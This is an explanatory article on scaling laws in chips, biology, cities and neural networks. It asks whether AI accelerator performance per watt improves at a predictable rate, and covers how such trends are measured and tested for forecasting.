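# Scaling laws across technologies, and whether AI chip performance per watt doubles at a predictable rate

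## What a scaling law is, and what performance per watt measures

A scaling law is a regular quantitative relation between a property of a system and the system's size, its cumulative production, or time. Biologists use such laws to relate an animal's metabolism to its weight, economists to relate the price of a solar panel to the number already built, and engineers to relate the number of transistors on a chip to the year. Many of these laws are purely empirical. Researchers plot the data and find that a straight line fits, but have no deeper principle that guarantees the line will continue.

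How much computation a data centre can do with a given power supply depends on its chips' performance per watt. For the chips that train and run AI models, this has risen for years at a rate that invites comparison with Moore's law, but it is less clear whether the rise is regular enough to forecast. Part of the difficulty is that people use "scaling law" for several different relations and "performance per watt" for several different quantities.

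### Three relations that share a name

A power law has the form y = a·x^b, where a and b are constants and x is usually a size. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, so the data form a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. If b is 0.75, a system 16 times larger has 8 times as much of y, whatever the starting size. The formula does not include time, so a power law in size does not predict when y will reach a given value.

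An exponential trend is growth or decline by a constant percentage each year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) write it for the cost of a technology as p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), where μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. The trend plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A cost that falls by 10% a year is about 35% of its starting level after ten years.

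An experience curve measures progress against cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, instead of against time. It is also called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual formula, Y = a·X^b, where Y is the average unit cost, X the cumulative number of units, a the cost of the first unit, and b a negative number. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^b, which engineers call the learning rate. If b is −0.32, the learning rate is about 20%, and a product that costs $100 at the first unit costs about $80 at the second, $64 at the fourth and $51 at the eighth.

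The experience curve is a power law, but in practice it is easy to confuse with an exponential trend. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as X(t) = X(0)·e^(rt), then the formula for Y gives a cost that also changes exponentially with time, at the rate μ = b·r. For example, if production grows by 25% a year and the learning rate is 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and a plot of cost against time looks the same as an exponential trend that involves no learning. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) describes the two laws as "observationally equivalent" in this case. The case is also common. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies it studied.

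The two laws give different forecasts when production growth slows. Under an experience curve, improvement slows too, while under an exponential trend it continues at the same rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, expect that solar deployment cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Their median forecast for the cost of solar power in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour from the exponential trend, and $12 to $15 from the experience curve under plausible deployment scenarios. Any trend that researchers fit to AI chips during a production boom is ambiguous in the same way, because the improvement could depend on either time or cumulative production.

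### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A popular shortcut, 70 divided by the percentage growth, works for slow growth but underestimates the doubling time at faster rates. At 55% a year, it gives 1.3 years instead of 1.6.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.0 years | 10 times |
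| 34% | 2.4 years | 19 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29 times |
| 55% | 1.6 years | 80 times |

The 40% row matches an estimate by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles every two years.

If performance per watt doubles every 1.6 years, a data centre with a fixed power supply can do about 80 times as much computation after a decade. If it doubles every 3.0 years, the increase is only 10 times. Even an increase in annual growth from 34% to 40% raises the ten-year figure by about half. A forecast is therefore only useful if the data can determine the growth rate to within a few percentage points.

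### What Moore's law states

The most famous exponential trend in technology comes from Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote about the number of components, such as transistors and resistors, on a single chip that makes the cost per component lowest. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a larger share of chips defective. The lowest cost per component came at about 50 components in 1965. Moore observed that this number had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year", saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975.

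Ten years later, Moore (1975) revised the rate in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. He divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore thought this cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. (The Computer History Museum's web page *1965* attributes the slower rate partly to a growing share of microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips, but Moore based his revision on the limited room left for cleverness.) This is a useful precedent for AI chips because the smooth trend was the product of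 several separate improvements, one of which was about to run out.

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, which doubles every year in the 1965 version and every two years in the 1975 version. It does not cover speed or energy. In a short passage on heat in the 1965 article, Moore notes that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit of area, but he gives no rate. Others soon used the name more broadly. Farmer and Lafond mention the popular version in which computing speed doubles every 18 months, and forecasting researchers, themselves included, often use "Moore's law" for any exponential fall in cost. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, advertises "performance gains beyond Moore's law", which compares a speed with a count of components. Koomey's law does concern energy, and it is based on separate data.

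### What counts as performance, and what counts as a watt

An accelerator is a chip built or adapted for neural network arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI's database of over 180 accelerators generally includes a GPU or TPU if a developer has used it to train a notable model or a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. The database leaves out ordinary processors (CPUs).

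One multiplication or addition of the kind these chips perform is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number a chip does each second, and a TFLOP is a trillion operations. Since a watt is one joule of energy per second, the seconds cancel when one divides speed by power:

(FLOP / second) ÷ (joules / second) = FLOP / joule

Performance per watt is the number of operations a chip performs per joule of energy. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020, at 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format and 400 watts. That is about 0.78 TFLOP per joule, or 1.3 trillionths of a joule per operation. A designer can also make a chip faster without improving its performance per watt, by letting it draw more power. The A100's successor, the H100, is about 3.2 times as fast in the same format, but its power rating is 1.75 times as high, so its performance per watt is only 1.8 times as great.

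These figures depend on the number format, which sets how many bits (zeros and ones) represent each value. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and so on down to FP8 and FP4. Shorter formats are less precise but need less storage and less energy per operation, and AI developers have adopted them as new chips supported them. Since 2017, accelerators have also had tensor cores, which are circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic that neural networks depend on. Chipmakers rate tensor cores separately from the rest of the chip.

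Chip speed ratings can also be dense or sparse. A dense rating measures a chip's speed when it processes every number. A sparse rating assumes that a fixed share of the numbers are zeros, which the chip skips, and counts the skipped work as done. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists sparse figures for the tensor cores, with a footnote that the dense figures are half as high. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* uses dense figures throughout, which is safer for comparisons over time.

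The table shows how much these choices matter for a single chip. The speeds come from specifications the University of Tübingen publishes for users of its computing cluster, and the last column gives each speed divided by the chip's 700-watt power rating.

| H100 (SXM version) | TFLOP/s | TFLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 0.10 |
| FP16, tensor cores, dense | 990 | 1.4 |
| FP16, tensor cores, sparse | 1,979 | 2.8 |
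| FP8, tensor cores, dense | 1,979 | 2.8 |
| FP8, tensor cores, sparse | 3,958 | 5.7 |

The highest figure is 59 times the lowest. The meaning of "sparse" has also changed. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reported in 2026 that the sparse mode of NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU skips values that are merely close to zero. Sparse ratings for Rubin and the H100 therefore rest on different assumptions.

For power, most studies use the thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat a chip's cooling must be able to remove, because every datasheet gives it and few people have measured actual consumption. But manufacturers partly choose the TDP. NVIDIA also sells the H100 as a plug-in card limited to 300 to 350 watts, with about three-quarters of the speed of the version in the table at half the power. On paper, the card achieves about 2.2 TFLOP per joule in dense FP16, about 50% more than the version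 in the table, if it can hold its peak speed within 350 watts. If performance per watt grows 40% a year, an improvement of that size takes about 15 months.

Some figures use the power of a whole site instead. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 160 × 10^18 FLOP/s in dense FP16, or 1.6 TFLOP per joule. That is barely more than the H100 achieved by itself. But the site's power works out to 2,500 watts per GPU, and much of that presumably goes to other processors, networking and cooling, which the H100's TDP excludes. The small difference therefore doesn't show that progress has stopped.

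All of these are peak figures, the theoretical maximum for a chip whose arithmetic circuits never wait for data. Delivered performance, what a real workload achieves, is lower. In a worked example, Epoch AI assumes that a training run on the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, achieves 30% of the chip's 125 TFLOP/s peak, or 37.5 TFLOP/s. Delivered performance per watt need not fall by the same proportion, because a chip that spends time waiting usually draws less than its TDP, by an amount that has to be measured.

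### Three tests for a Moore-like law

A Moore-like law for AI chips would first require a steady rate of improvement, which a good fit to the whole period does not guarantee. Suppose performance per watt doubled every two years for five years, and then every three years for the next five. The average over the decade is a doubling every 2.4 years, but projecting that average over the following five years would overshoot by a third if the slower rate persisted. Fitting the earlier and later years separately and comparing the slopes would reveal the change. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks of this kind in their data on 53 technologies, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

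The rate should also be similar under different reasonable measures. The H100's figures span a factor of 59, but a researcher who uses dense FP16 for every chip will still get a consistent growth rate. Changing the measure between chips can greatly change the result. From the A100 to the H100, performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.8 in dense FP16, but comparing the A100's dense FP16 figure with the H100's sparse FP8 figure gives a factor of more than 7. Part of that larger gain is real, because developers use shorter formats when they can. Estimates of growth in speed also depend on the measure. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds growth of 36% a year in 16-bit operations, while Epoch AI elsewhere gives around 20% a year for the raw number of operations, before counting the gains from tensor cores and shorter formats.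 If growth in performance per watt varies in the same way, there is no single rate to call a law.

The hardest test is to predict data that were not used in the fit. Researchers usually run it as a hindcast. Lafond and colleagues estimate the trend from only six consecutive years of data, forecast every later year on record, and note the errors. They then move the window along and repeat. This guards against formulas flexible enough to fit any past data. Nagy and colleagues tried one that combined an exponential trend with an experience curve. It fitted the old data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from their comparison.

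A forecast error is also hard to interpret without knowing how large an error to expect. Farmer and Lafond assume that each year's unexpected change shifts the level permanently, so these shifts accumulate and the expected error grows with the forecast horizon, even when the true growth rate is known. They had to pool many technologies to estimate these errors, because a typical series had only 15 or 20 annual points. AI chips in their current form have fewer, since tensor cores date from 2017.

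## Size laws in animals, cities and neural networks

### The square-cube law

Some power laws in size follow from geometry alone. If the edge of a cube doubles, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each unit of volume has half as much surface. For objects of any one shape, surface area is proportional to volume to the power 2/3, and an object with 1,000 times the volume has 100 times the surface. This is the square-cube law. It needs no measurements to support it, and it fails only when the shape changes with size. (Engineers derived Dennard scaling, the rule for a shrinking transistor's power, by similar reasoning.)

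A resting animal loses heat mostly through its surface. If all animals had the same shape and density, and produced heat only as fast as their surface released it, the law implies that their metabolic rate would grow as mass to the power 2/3. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another would then need about 460 times as much energy. Clarke (2025), in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*, traces this "surface law" to work published in 1839 and 1857, when researchers wanted to know how much food livestock required.

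### Kleiber's law

In 1932 Max Kleiber compared the basal metabolic rates of animals, the rates at which they use energy when fasting and inactive. From 13 data points, with average masses from 0.15 to 679 kilograms, he concluded that metabolic rate grows as mass to the power 3/4. With that exponent, an animal 10,000 times as heavy needs 1,000 times as much energy, or a tenth as much per kilogram. Kleiber and his contemporary Brody, who obtained an exponent of 0.73, were both surprised because they had expected 2/3, according to *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology* (Savage, Gillooly and colleagues, 2004).

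The two exponents are hard to tell apart because their predictions differ by only a factor of two across Kleiber's whole range, in which the heaviest animal weighs about 4,500 times as much as the lightest. Some of the later support for 3/4 was also weaker than it looked. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism* (2001), Dodds, Rothman and Weitz re-examined the early data sets and found that 32 of the 67 data points for mammals on Brody's list were artificial, most of them calculated from earlier equations. Biologists often cite Hemmingsen's 1960 survey as confirmation, but he drew a line with the slope of 0.73 that Kleiber and Brody had already established instead of calculating a best fit.

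### The branching-network explanation

Heat loss gives an exponent of 2/3, so it can't explain 3/4. In 1997 West, Brown and Enquist proposed that metabolism is instead limited by the supply of nutrients through the blood vessels. They assumed that the vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that the capillaries at the ends are the same size in every animal, and that natural selection has minimised the energy needed to move the blood.

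In the model, blood vessels branch from the aorta down to the capillaries, with each vessel splitting into n smaller ones. Suppose each vessel serves a region whose volume is proportional to the cube of the vessel's length. The regions at every level must together fill the same body, so n times as many vessels must each be shorter by a factor of n^(1/3). If each vessel splits into eight, for example, the branches are half as long. West, Brown and Enquist used the energy condition to find the branches' width, and concluded that for pulsing blood the best arrangement gives the branches the same combined cross-section as the vessel they came from.

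These two rules determine how much blood an animal needs. Since the combined cross-section is the same at every level, the volume of blood at a level depends only on the length of the vessels there, and the long vessels near the heart hold most of the blood. If one animal has 1,000 times as many capillaries as another, its combined cross-section is 1,000 times as large and its main vessels are 10 times as long (the cube root of 1,000), so it needs about 10,000 times as much blood. Blood volume is proportional to body mass, and metabolic rate is assumed to be proportional to the number of capillaries. The larger animal therefore has about 10,000 times the mass but 1,000 times the metabolic rate, which matches Kleiber's exponent of 3/4. In this account, larger animals need less energy per kilogram because more of their blood is in long vessels.

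Dodds and colleagues accept that 3/4 follows from this branching pattern, but they dispute that the pattern follows from minimising energy. For steady flow, minimising energy gives an exponent of about 1. For pulsing flow, they found that the equations contradict each other and imply vessel walls of negative thickness, and that reasonable corrections to the equations give an exponent of 6/7. They also question the link between capillaries and basal metabolism, because not all capillaries deliver oxygen at once in a resting animal. One can still assume the branching pattern, which real blood vessels resemble, but then the theory assumes much of what it was meant to explain.

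### Whether the exponent is 3/4

Dodds and colleagues treated 2/3 as the default exponent and tested whether the data were strong enough to reject it. The data for 398 bird species did not reject 2/3 and clearly ruled out 3/4, with a fitted exponent of 0.664. For mammals, the exponent was 0.668 for the 357 species lighter than 10 kilograms and 0.877 for the 34 heavier species. For all 391 mammal species together it was 0.710, which is statistically incompatible with both 2/3 and 3/4. Dodds and colleagues concluded that there was no compelling evidence for any simple law, including a 2/3 law.

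Savage and colleagues, who included West, Brown and Enquist, replied with data on 626 mammal species. A direct fit gave an exponent of 0.712, again incompatible with both 2/3 and 3/4. They argued that this fit was biased because 477 of the species weighed less than a kilogram. To correct this, they sorted the species into 52 classes by mass, averaged each class, and gave every class equal weight. The exponent rose to 0.737, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.711 to 0.762 that includes 3/4 and excludes 2/3. They also pointed out that basal metabolism is hard to measure and that other traits support the theory. For example, heart and breathing rates fall roughly as mass to the power −1/4.

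Giving more weight to large animals is a reasonable way to stop small mammals from dominating the fit, and it changed the slope systematically. That should not happen if the data form a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the change suggests that the line bends. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, reported a slope that increases with mass in two large collections of data. Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues measured the bend in detail in *Curvature in metabolic scaling* (2010).

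Kolokotrones and colleagues used measurements from 637 species of mammals and added a squared term to the usual straight-line formula:

log B = b₀ + b₁·log M + b₂·(log M)²

Here B is metabolic rate and M is mass. If b₂ is zero, the relation is a pure power law. They estimated a positive b₂. If the true value were zero, the probability of a result this extreme would be about one in a billion. When they also corrected for body temperature, the local exponent ranged from 0.57 for the smallest mammals to 0.87 for the largest. A tenfold increase in mass therefore goes with about 3.7 times the metabolic rate at the small end and about 7.4 times at the large end.

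This curvature explains much of the long disagreement over the slope, because the slope of a straight line fitted to curved data depends on which animals researchers include. Kolokotrones and colleagues could predict the exponents of earlier studies from the distribution of masses in each data set. The curve also came close to the metabolic rates of the orca and the Asian elephant, which they had left out of the fit, while the straight line did poorly for large mammals.

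The straight line still explained 95.8% of the variation in the logarithmic data, compared with 96.1% for the curved version. Most researchers would call the straight line's fit excellent, but it was compatible with an exponent that changed by half from one end of the range to the other. The straight line's error was largest at the ends, where extrapolation begins.

The bend is also a problem for the network theory. The original model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large animals. For real animals, it implies a slope that falls towards 3/4 as mass increases, but in the data the slope rises. Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the theory could produce the right kind of bend if the change from pulsing to smooth flow happened a fixed fraction of the way along the network, instead of a fixed number of branchings from the capillaries. That version fitted almost as well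 as the squared formula, but they did not establish that it is physically realistic.

Heat loss is a rival explanation. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* treats metabolic rate as the sum of the energy the body converts into work, which is proportional to mass, and the heat lost through its surface, which is proportional to mass to the power 2/3. This sum fits the same 637 species as well as the squared formula does, with two free parameters instead of three. Several mechanisms can reproduce the same curve, so a good fit isn't enough to identify the right one.

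*The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate* covers the energy that animals use in the wild, over a similar range of masses. The data for mammals also appear to curve, but the average slope is close to 2/3, which a shortage of large animals cannot explain. More recently, *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* states that 3/4 is probably not universal but may be reasonably accurate for larger mammals.

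### Cities

West later helped search for similar laws in cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected data from the United States, China and Europe and fitted power laws relating various quantities to a city's population. The exponents fell into three groups. Infrastructure grows more slowly than population, household needs grow in proportion to it, and economic output grows faster. The table gives some of their estimates, and its last column compares a city with another half its size.

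| Quantity | Exponent | 95% confidence interval | With twice the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 71% more |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 78% more |
| Household electricity, Germany | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 100% more |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 1.09 to 1.13 | 117% more |
| GDP, China | 1.15 | 1.06 to 1.23 | 122% more |
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 1.25 to 1.29 | 141% more |

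Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the low exponents to economies of scale, as in the supply networks of animals, and the high ones to social interaction, which has no equivalent in biology. Serious crime (exponent 1.16) and new AIDS cases (1.23) in the United States also rise faster than population.

An animal has an obvious boundary, but researchers have to choose one for a city. Bettencourt and colleagues used official areas that included, as far as possible, the places people commute from. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, tested how much this choice matters. They divided England and Wales into 8,850 small districts and joined neighbouring districts whose population density exceeded a threshold. To each resulting city, they then added the districts that sent it more than a given share of their commuters. By varying the thresholds,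 they produced more than 20,000 different maps of the cities.

Most quantities, including total income, were roughly proportional to population on every map, although the theory predicts an exponent above 1 for income. Where the relation was not proportional, the exponent changed considerably with the boundaries, most clearly for patents. The patent exponent was above 1 when Arcaute and colleagues included all cities with more than 10,000 people, but when they raised the minimum to 50,000, they could no longer rule out an exponent of exactly 1. Some cities with over 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had far more than expected for its size.

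Arcaute and colleagues note that London's dominance may distort the whole British system, so their results don't show that the American exponents are wrong. But other studies have also found that the exponents depend on how cities are defined. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) compares cities defined by built-up area with cities defined by commuting and finds that some quantities move from one group of exponents to another. According to *How the geometry of cities explains urban scaling laws* (2019), changing a city's boundary can move an exponent from below 1 to above 1. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025), which examines Danish cities, also treats the exponents as dependent on the definition.

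The confidence intervals in the table show how precisely the data determine the exponent for a given set of boundaries, so they do not include the uncertainty about where to draw those boundaries. For American patents, the interval is only 0.04 wide.

### Neural networks

In machine learning, scaling laws relate the quality of a model to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of quality is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts text. The resources are the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), the amount of training data, and the compute (the total number of operations). *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, in the magazine Asterisk, summarises the law OpenAI published in 2020, under which 10 times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes roughly a million times as much compute.

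Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the form that is now standard:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade off model size against data. The best balance depends on α and β. If they are equal, N and D should both grow as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute should go into 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. OpenAI originally recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind revised this to roughly equal growth in N and D.

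With the best balance at every compute budget, the formula reduces to L = E + K·C^(−κ), where C is compute and K and κ are constants. The floor, E, makes this harder to check than Kleiber's law, because only the loss in excess of E forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss follows a curve that flattens as it approaches E. Researchers have to estimate E from the same data, and an error in that estimate bends the line.

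Recent work has extended these laws to number formats, networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, and the compute a model uses when answering. Lu reads this work as evidence that the relation between compute and loss holds when the method of computation changes. Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a mathematical form for training after the initial phase or for compute used in answering. Lu's paper interprets earlier results without new fits, so it is not independent evidence that the relation holds. It is also unclear what a given fall in loss means for the tasks a model can perform.

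### Why a straight line is not enough

Researchers in all three fields have relied on data that look straight on logarithmic axes, but that appearance can prove little. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) showed this in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* for a different kind of power law, which describes how often each size occurs, such as how many cities have a million people. They drew three artificial samples of 100 values each from a true power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

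The log-normal is especially hard to distinguish from a power law because it is a parabola on logarithmic axes, and a short piece of a wide parabola is almost a straight line. The mammal data have the same problem, since the formula with a squared term that Kolokotrones and colleagues fitted is also a parabola on those axes. In both cases, the curve is visible only over a wide range of sizes or with a large amount of data.

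The usual way of estimating the exponent, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of a histogram, can also fail badly. Clauset and colleagues tried it on 10,000 values generated from a power law with a true exponent of 2.5. The fit gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on how they grouped the values. The estimated errors were much too small to reveal the mistake.

They proposed a procedure with three steps:

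1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. At the same time, estimate the smallest size at which the power law holds, because few real data sets follow one over their whole range.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measure how far each one strays from its own best fit. If no more than 10% of them stray further than the real data do, reject the power law.
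3. Fit other distributions, such as the log-normal, and test whether any of them makes the data significantly more probable.

Clauset and colleagues applied this to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. They firmly rejected the power law for seven, including the sizes of earthquakes and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but in most cases the log-normal was just as plausible. Only word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave convincing support. For American city populations, the power law was plausible only above about 52,000 people, a range that includes 580 of more than 19,000 places. Even for those, the log-normal remained possible.

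Passing the test is weak evidence for a power law when the sample is small. With 100 values or fewer, the procedure typically could not reject the power law even for samples drawn from the other two distributions. This matters most for extrapolation, because two formulas that agree throughout the observed range can differ greatly beyond it. Clauset and colleagues give the example of predicting how often large earthquakes occur.

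Their procedure is for data on how often each value of a quantity occurs, so it does not apply directly to Kleiber's law or the city exponents, which relate two quantities. The equivalent check for those is to fit a curve as well as a line, as Kolokotrones and colleagues did, and see whether the exponent stays the same across the range. When the candidates fit the data about equally well, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking whether there is a theoretical reason to prefer one.

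### From comparing sizes to forecasting

The laws for animals and cities describe differences between things that exist at the same time. Kleiber's law describes living mice and elephants, and the exponent for wages comes from comparing large and small American cities in a single year. That exponent doesn't show that a particular city's wages will rise by 117% if its population doubles over the next 50 years, because the constant in front of the power law may also change, raising or lowering wages in cities of every size.

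A forecast therefore needs a second relation that describes how size changes with time. Bettencourt and colleagues derived one by assuming that a city uses its resources to maintain its present population and uses whatever is left to grow. If the resources have an exponent below 1, maintenance eventually takes all of them and growth stops. If the exponent is above 1, a city that starts with a surplus grows ever faster, and the formula gives an infinite population after a finite time. Bettencourt and colleagues point out that resources would run out first, so growth could continue only if repeated innovations reset the conditions. A modest error in the exponent has little effect on a comparison between two cities, but near 1 it can change this forecast from stagnation to explosive growth. For total income in England and Wales, Arcaute and colleagues found no clear departure from 1.

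An experience curve has the same gap, since it needs a forecast of production before it gives a date. For neural networks, Lu fills the gap by assuming a rate of improvement in efficiency, measured in useful operations per joule. If the energy supply is the same each year, accumulated compute depends on how often efficiency doubles. In Lu's illustration, which sets the scaling exponent κ at 0.063, the excess loss after ten years is about 14% lower if efficiency never improves, 25% lower if it doubles every two years, and 31% lower if it doubles every 16 months. The scaling law is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the doubling time, which researchers can only estimate from past data on efficiency. Lu's measure of efficiency combines chips, number formats, model design and software, and Lu finds no single agreed rate for all of these together.

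## Improvement trends across technologies, and tests of their predictions

### Wright's aircraft study

In 1922, Theodore Wright began to study how the cost of aeroplanes varied with the number built, and he published his results in 1936. Colasuonno (1967) recounts them in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, which reviews the early literature for the US Air Force. Wright found that the average labour per aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the number built doubled. Materials and overhead became cheaper too. His derivation assumed that the manufacturer made no major changes during production.

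Thompson (2012) reports in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that military planners had already worked with the idea for at least a decade. Thompson adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Costs fall partly because workers become more skilled, as that name suggests, but also because of better management, engineering changes and simpler tasks. Colasuonno thought it unclear how much of the saving came from workers' learning.

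Engineers soon disagreed about which cost the law describes. Wright applied the constant percentage to the average cost of all aeroplanes built so far, while J. R. Crawford, using data from the Second World War, applied it to the cost of the latest one. If Wright's version holds with a learning rate of 20%, the latest aeroplane takes about 68% as much labour as the average one. A buyer who confuses the two versions will therefore misjudge the next aeroplane's cost by a third or more.

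Another difficulty is that the parts of a total cost may fall at different rates. In 1952 W. Z. Hirsch found that each doubling of output cut labour by about 25% in assembly but only 13% in machining. Harold Asher pointed out in 1956 that the total can form a straight line on logarithmic axes only if all its parts have the same slope. If assembly and machining each take half the labour on the first unit, the first doubling saves 19% in total. After a thousand units, machining makes up four-fifths of the labour per unit, and the next doubling saves only 15%. An experience curve can therefore flatten even though every part of the process still follows Wright's law exactly.

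Armen Alchian of the RAND Corporation ran an early test of the law's predictions. An average curve for the whole industry, or for one type of aircraft, mispredicted the labour needed for the first 1,000 aircraft by about 25%. Curves fitted to a particular manufacturer's record did little better, with an error of 22%.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways of manufacturing a fixed design and left out improvements from new designs. Wright's law is now applied much more broadly, including to transistors and solar cells, which have gone through many new designs, so the claim that they follow it needs its own evidence.

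### Why production and time give the same curve

Wright's law is hard to tell apart from an exponential trend when cumulative production grows exponentially. In logarithmic form, the law is log y = log a + b·log x, where y is unit cost and x is cumulative production. If x grows exponentially at a rate r, log x rises by r each year. Log y then changes by a constant b·r each year, so y also follows an exponential trend.

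For solar modules, b is −0.380 in the data of Lafond and colleagues, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318, or about 37% a year. Multiplying the two numbers gives −0.121, the same as the logarithmic rate of cost change they measured directly, which is a decline of about 11% a year. After five years at these rates, cumulative production is 4.9 times as large and the cost is 45% lower under either law. The predicted and measured rates are nearly as close for transistors (−0.49 and −0.50), but they match less well for wind turbines (−0.025 and −0.038).

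Devendra Sahal noted in 1979 that the derivation also works in reverse. If cost falls exponentially and production grows exponentially, eliminating time from the two formulas gives Wright's law with b = μ/r. The data would then show a convincing experience curve even if production had no effect on cost. Causation can also run from cost to production, because a lower price usually increases sales.

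Years in which production jumped or slumped do little to separate the two laws, because cumulative production smooths them out. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly growth, in logarithmic terms, was 0.256 for production but only 0.040 for cumulative production. Even a volatile industry therefore tends to have smooth growth in cumulative production, which is hard to tell apart from a steady trend in time.

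### How fast different technologies improve

Farmer and Lafond assembled cost records for 66 technologies. The table gives some of their estimates, converted to percentages. The rates are historical, because the solar record ends in 2013 and others end earlier. The last column shows how far a single year's change typically departs from the average, on a logarithmic scale where 0.15 means about 15%.

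| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Standard deviation of yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 0.29 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 20 | −4% | 0.05 |
| Milk, US | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |
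| Crude oil | 23 | +1% (no clear trend) | 0.07 |

According to the title of an article in Gwern's *‘experience curve’ directory*, battery prices fell by 97% in three decades, which works out to about 11% a year. A study of 28 fields of technology, reported by the patent news site IPWatchdog, placed optical and wireless communications among the fastest to improve and batteries among the slower ones.

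Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically, so a fast trend doesn't come with a more precise forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that the standard deviation rises by about 0.76 for each unit of the improvement rate, and that this linear relation explains 87% of the variation. They know of no reason to expect such a relation in advance, but mention the possibility that research investments, like financial ones, trade higher returns against higher risk.

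Some technologies haven't become cheaper. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, and after inflation it costs roughly what it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive, and for several decades experts underestimated its future cost by a factor of about three. A technology can also stall in one respect while improving in others. Airliners fly no faster than in the 1960s, but they burn less fuel.

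### Which trends researchers record

The technologies with published trends are not a random sample. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count just over 30 fields with reliable measurements of improvement, and these fields cover less than 15% of US patents. Researchers can measure a rate of improvement directly only if people have recorded the same kind of performance for a long time, which is rare in software and clinical medicine.

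Singh and colleagues estimated improvement rates for 1,757 fields from patents granted between 1976 and 2015. According to a summary by ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, the estimates range from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 288.8% for network management software. More than 60% of the fields improve by less than 12.5% a year, so their performance takes about six years or longer to double. These rates are predicted from features of patents, so they are less certain than measured rates, but they suggest that the rapid progress of computing hardware is unusual.

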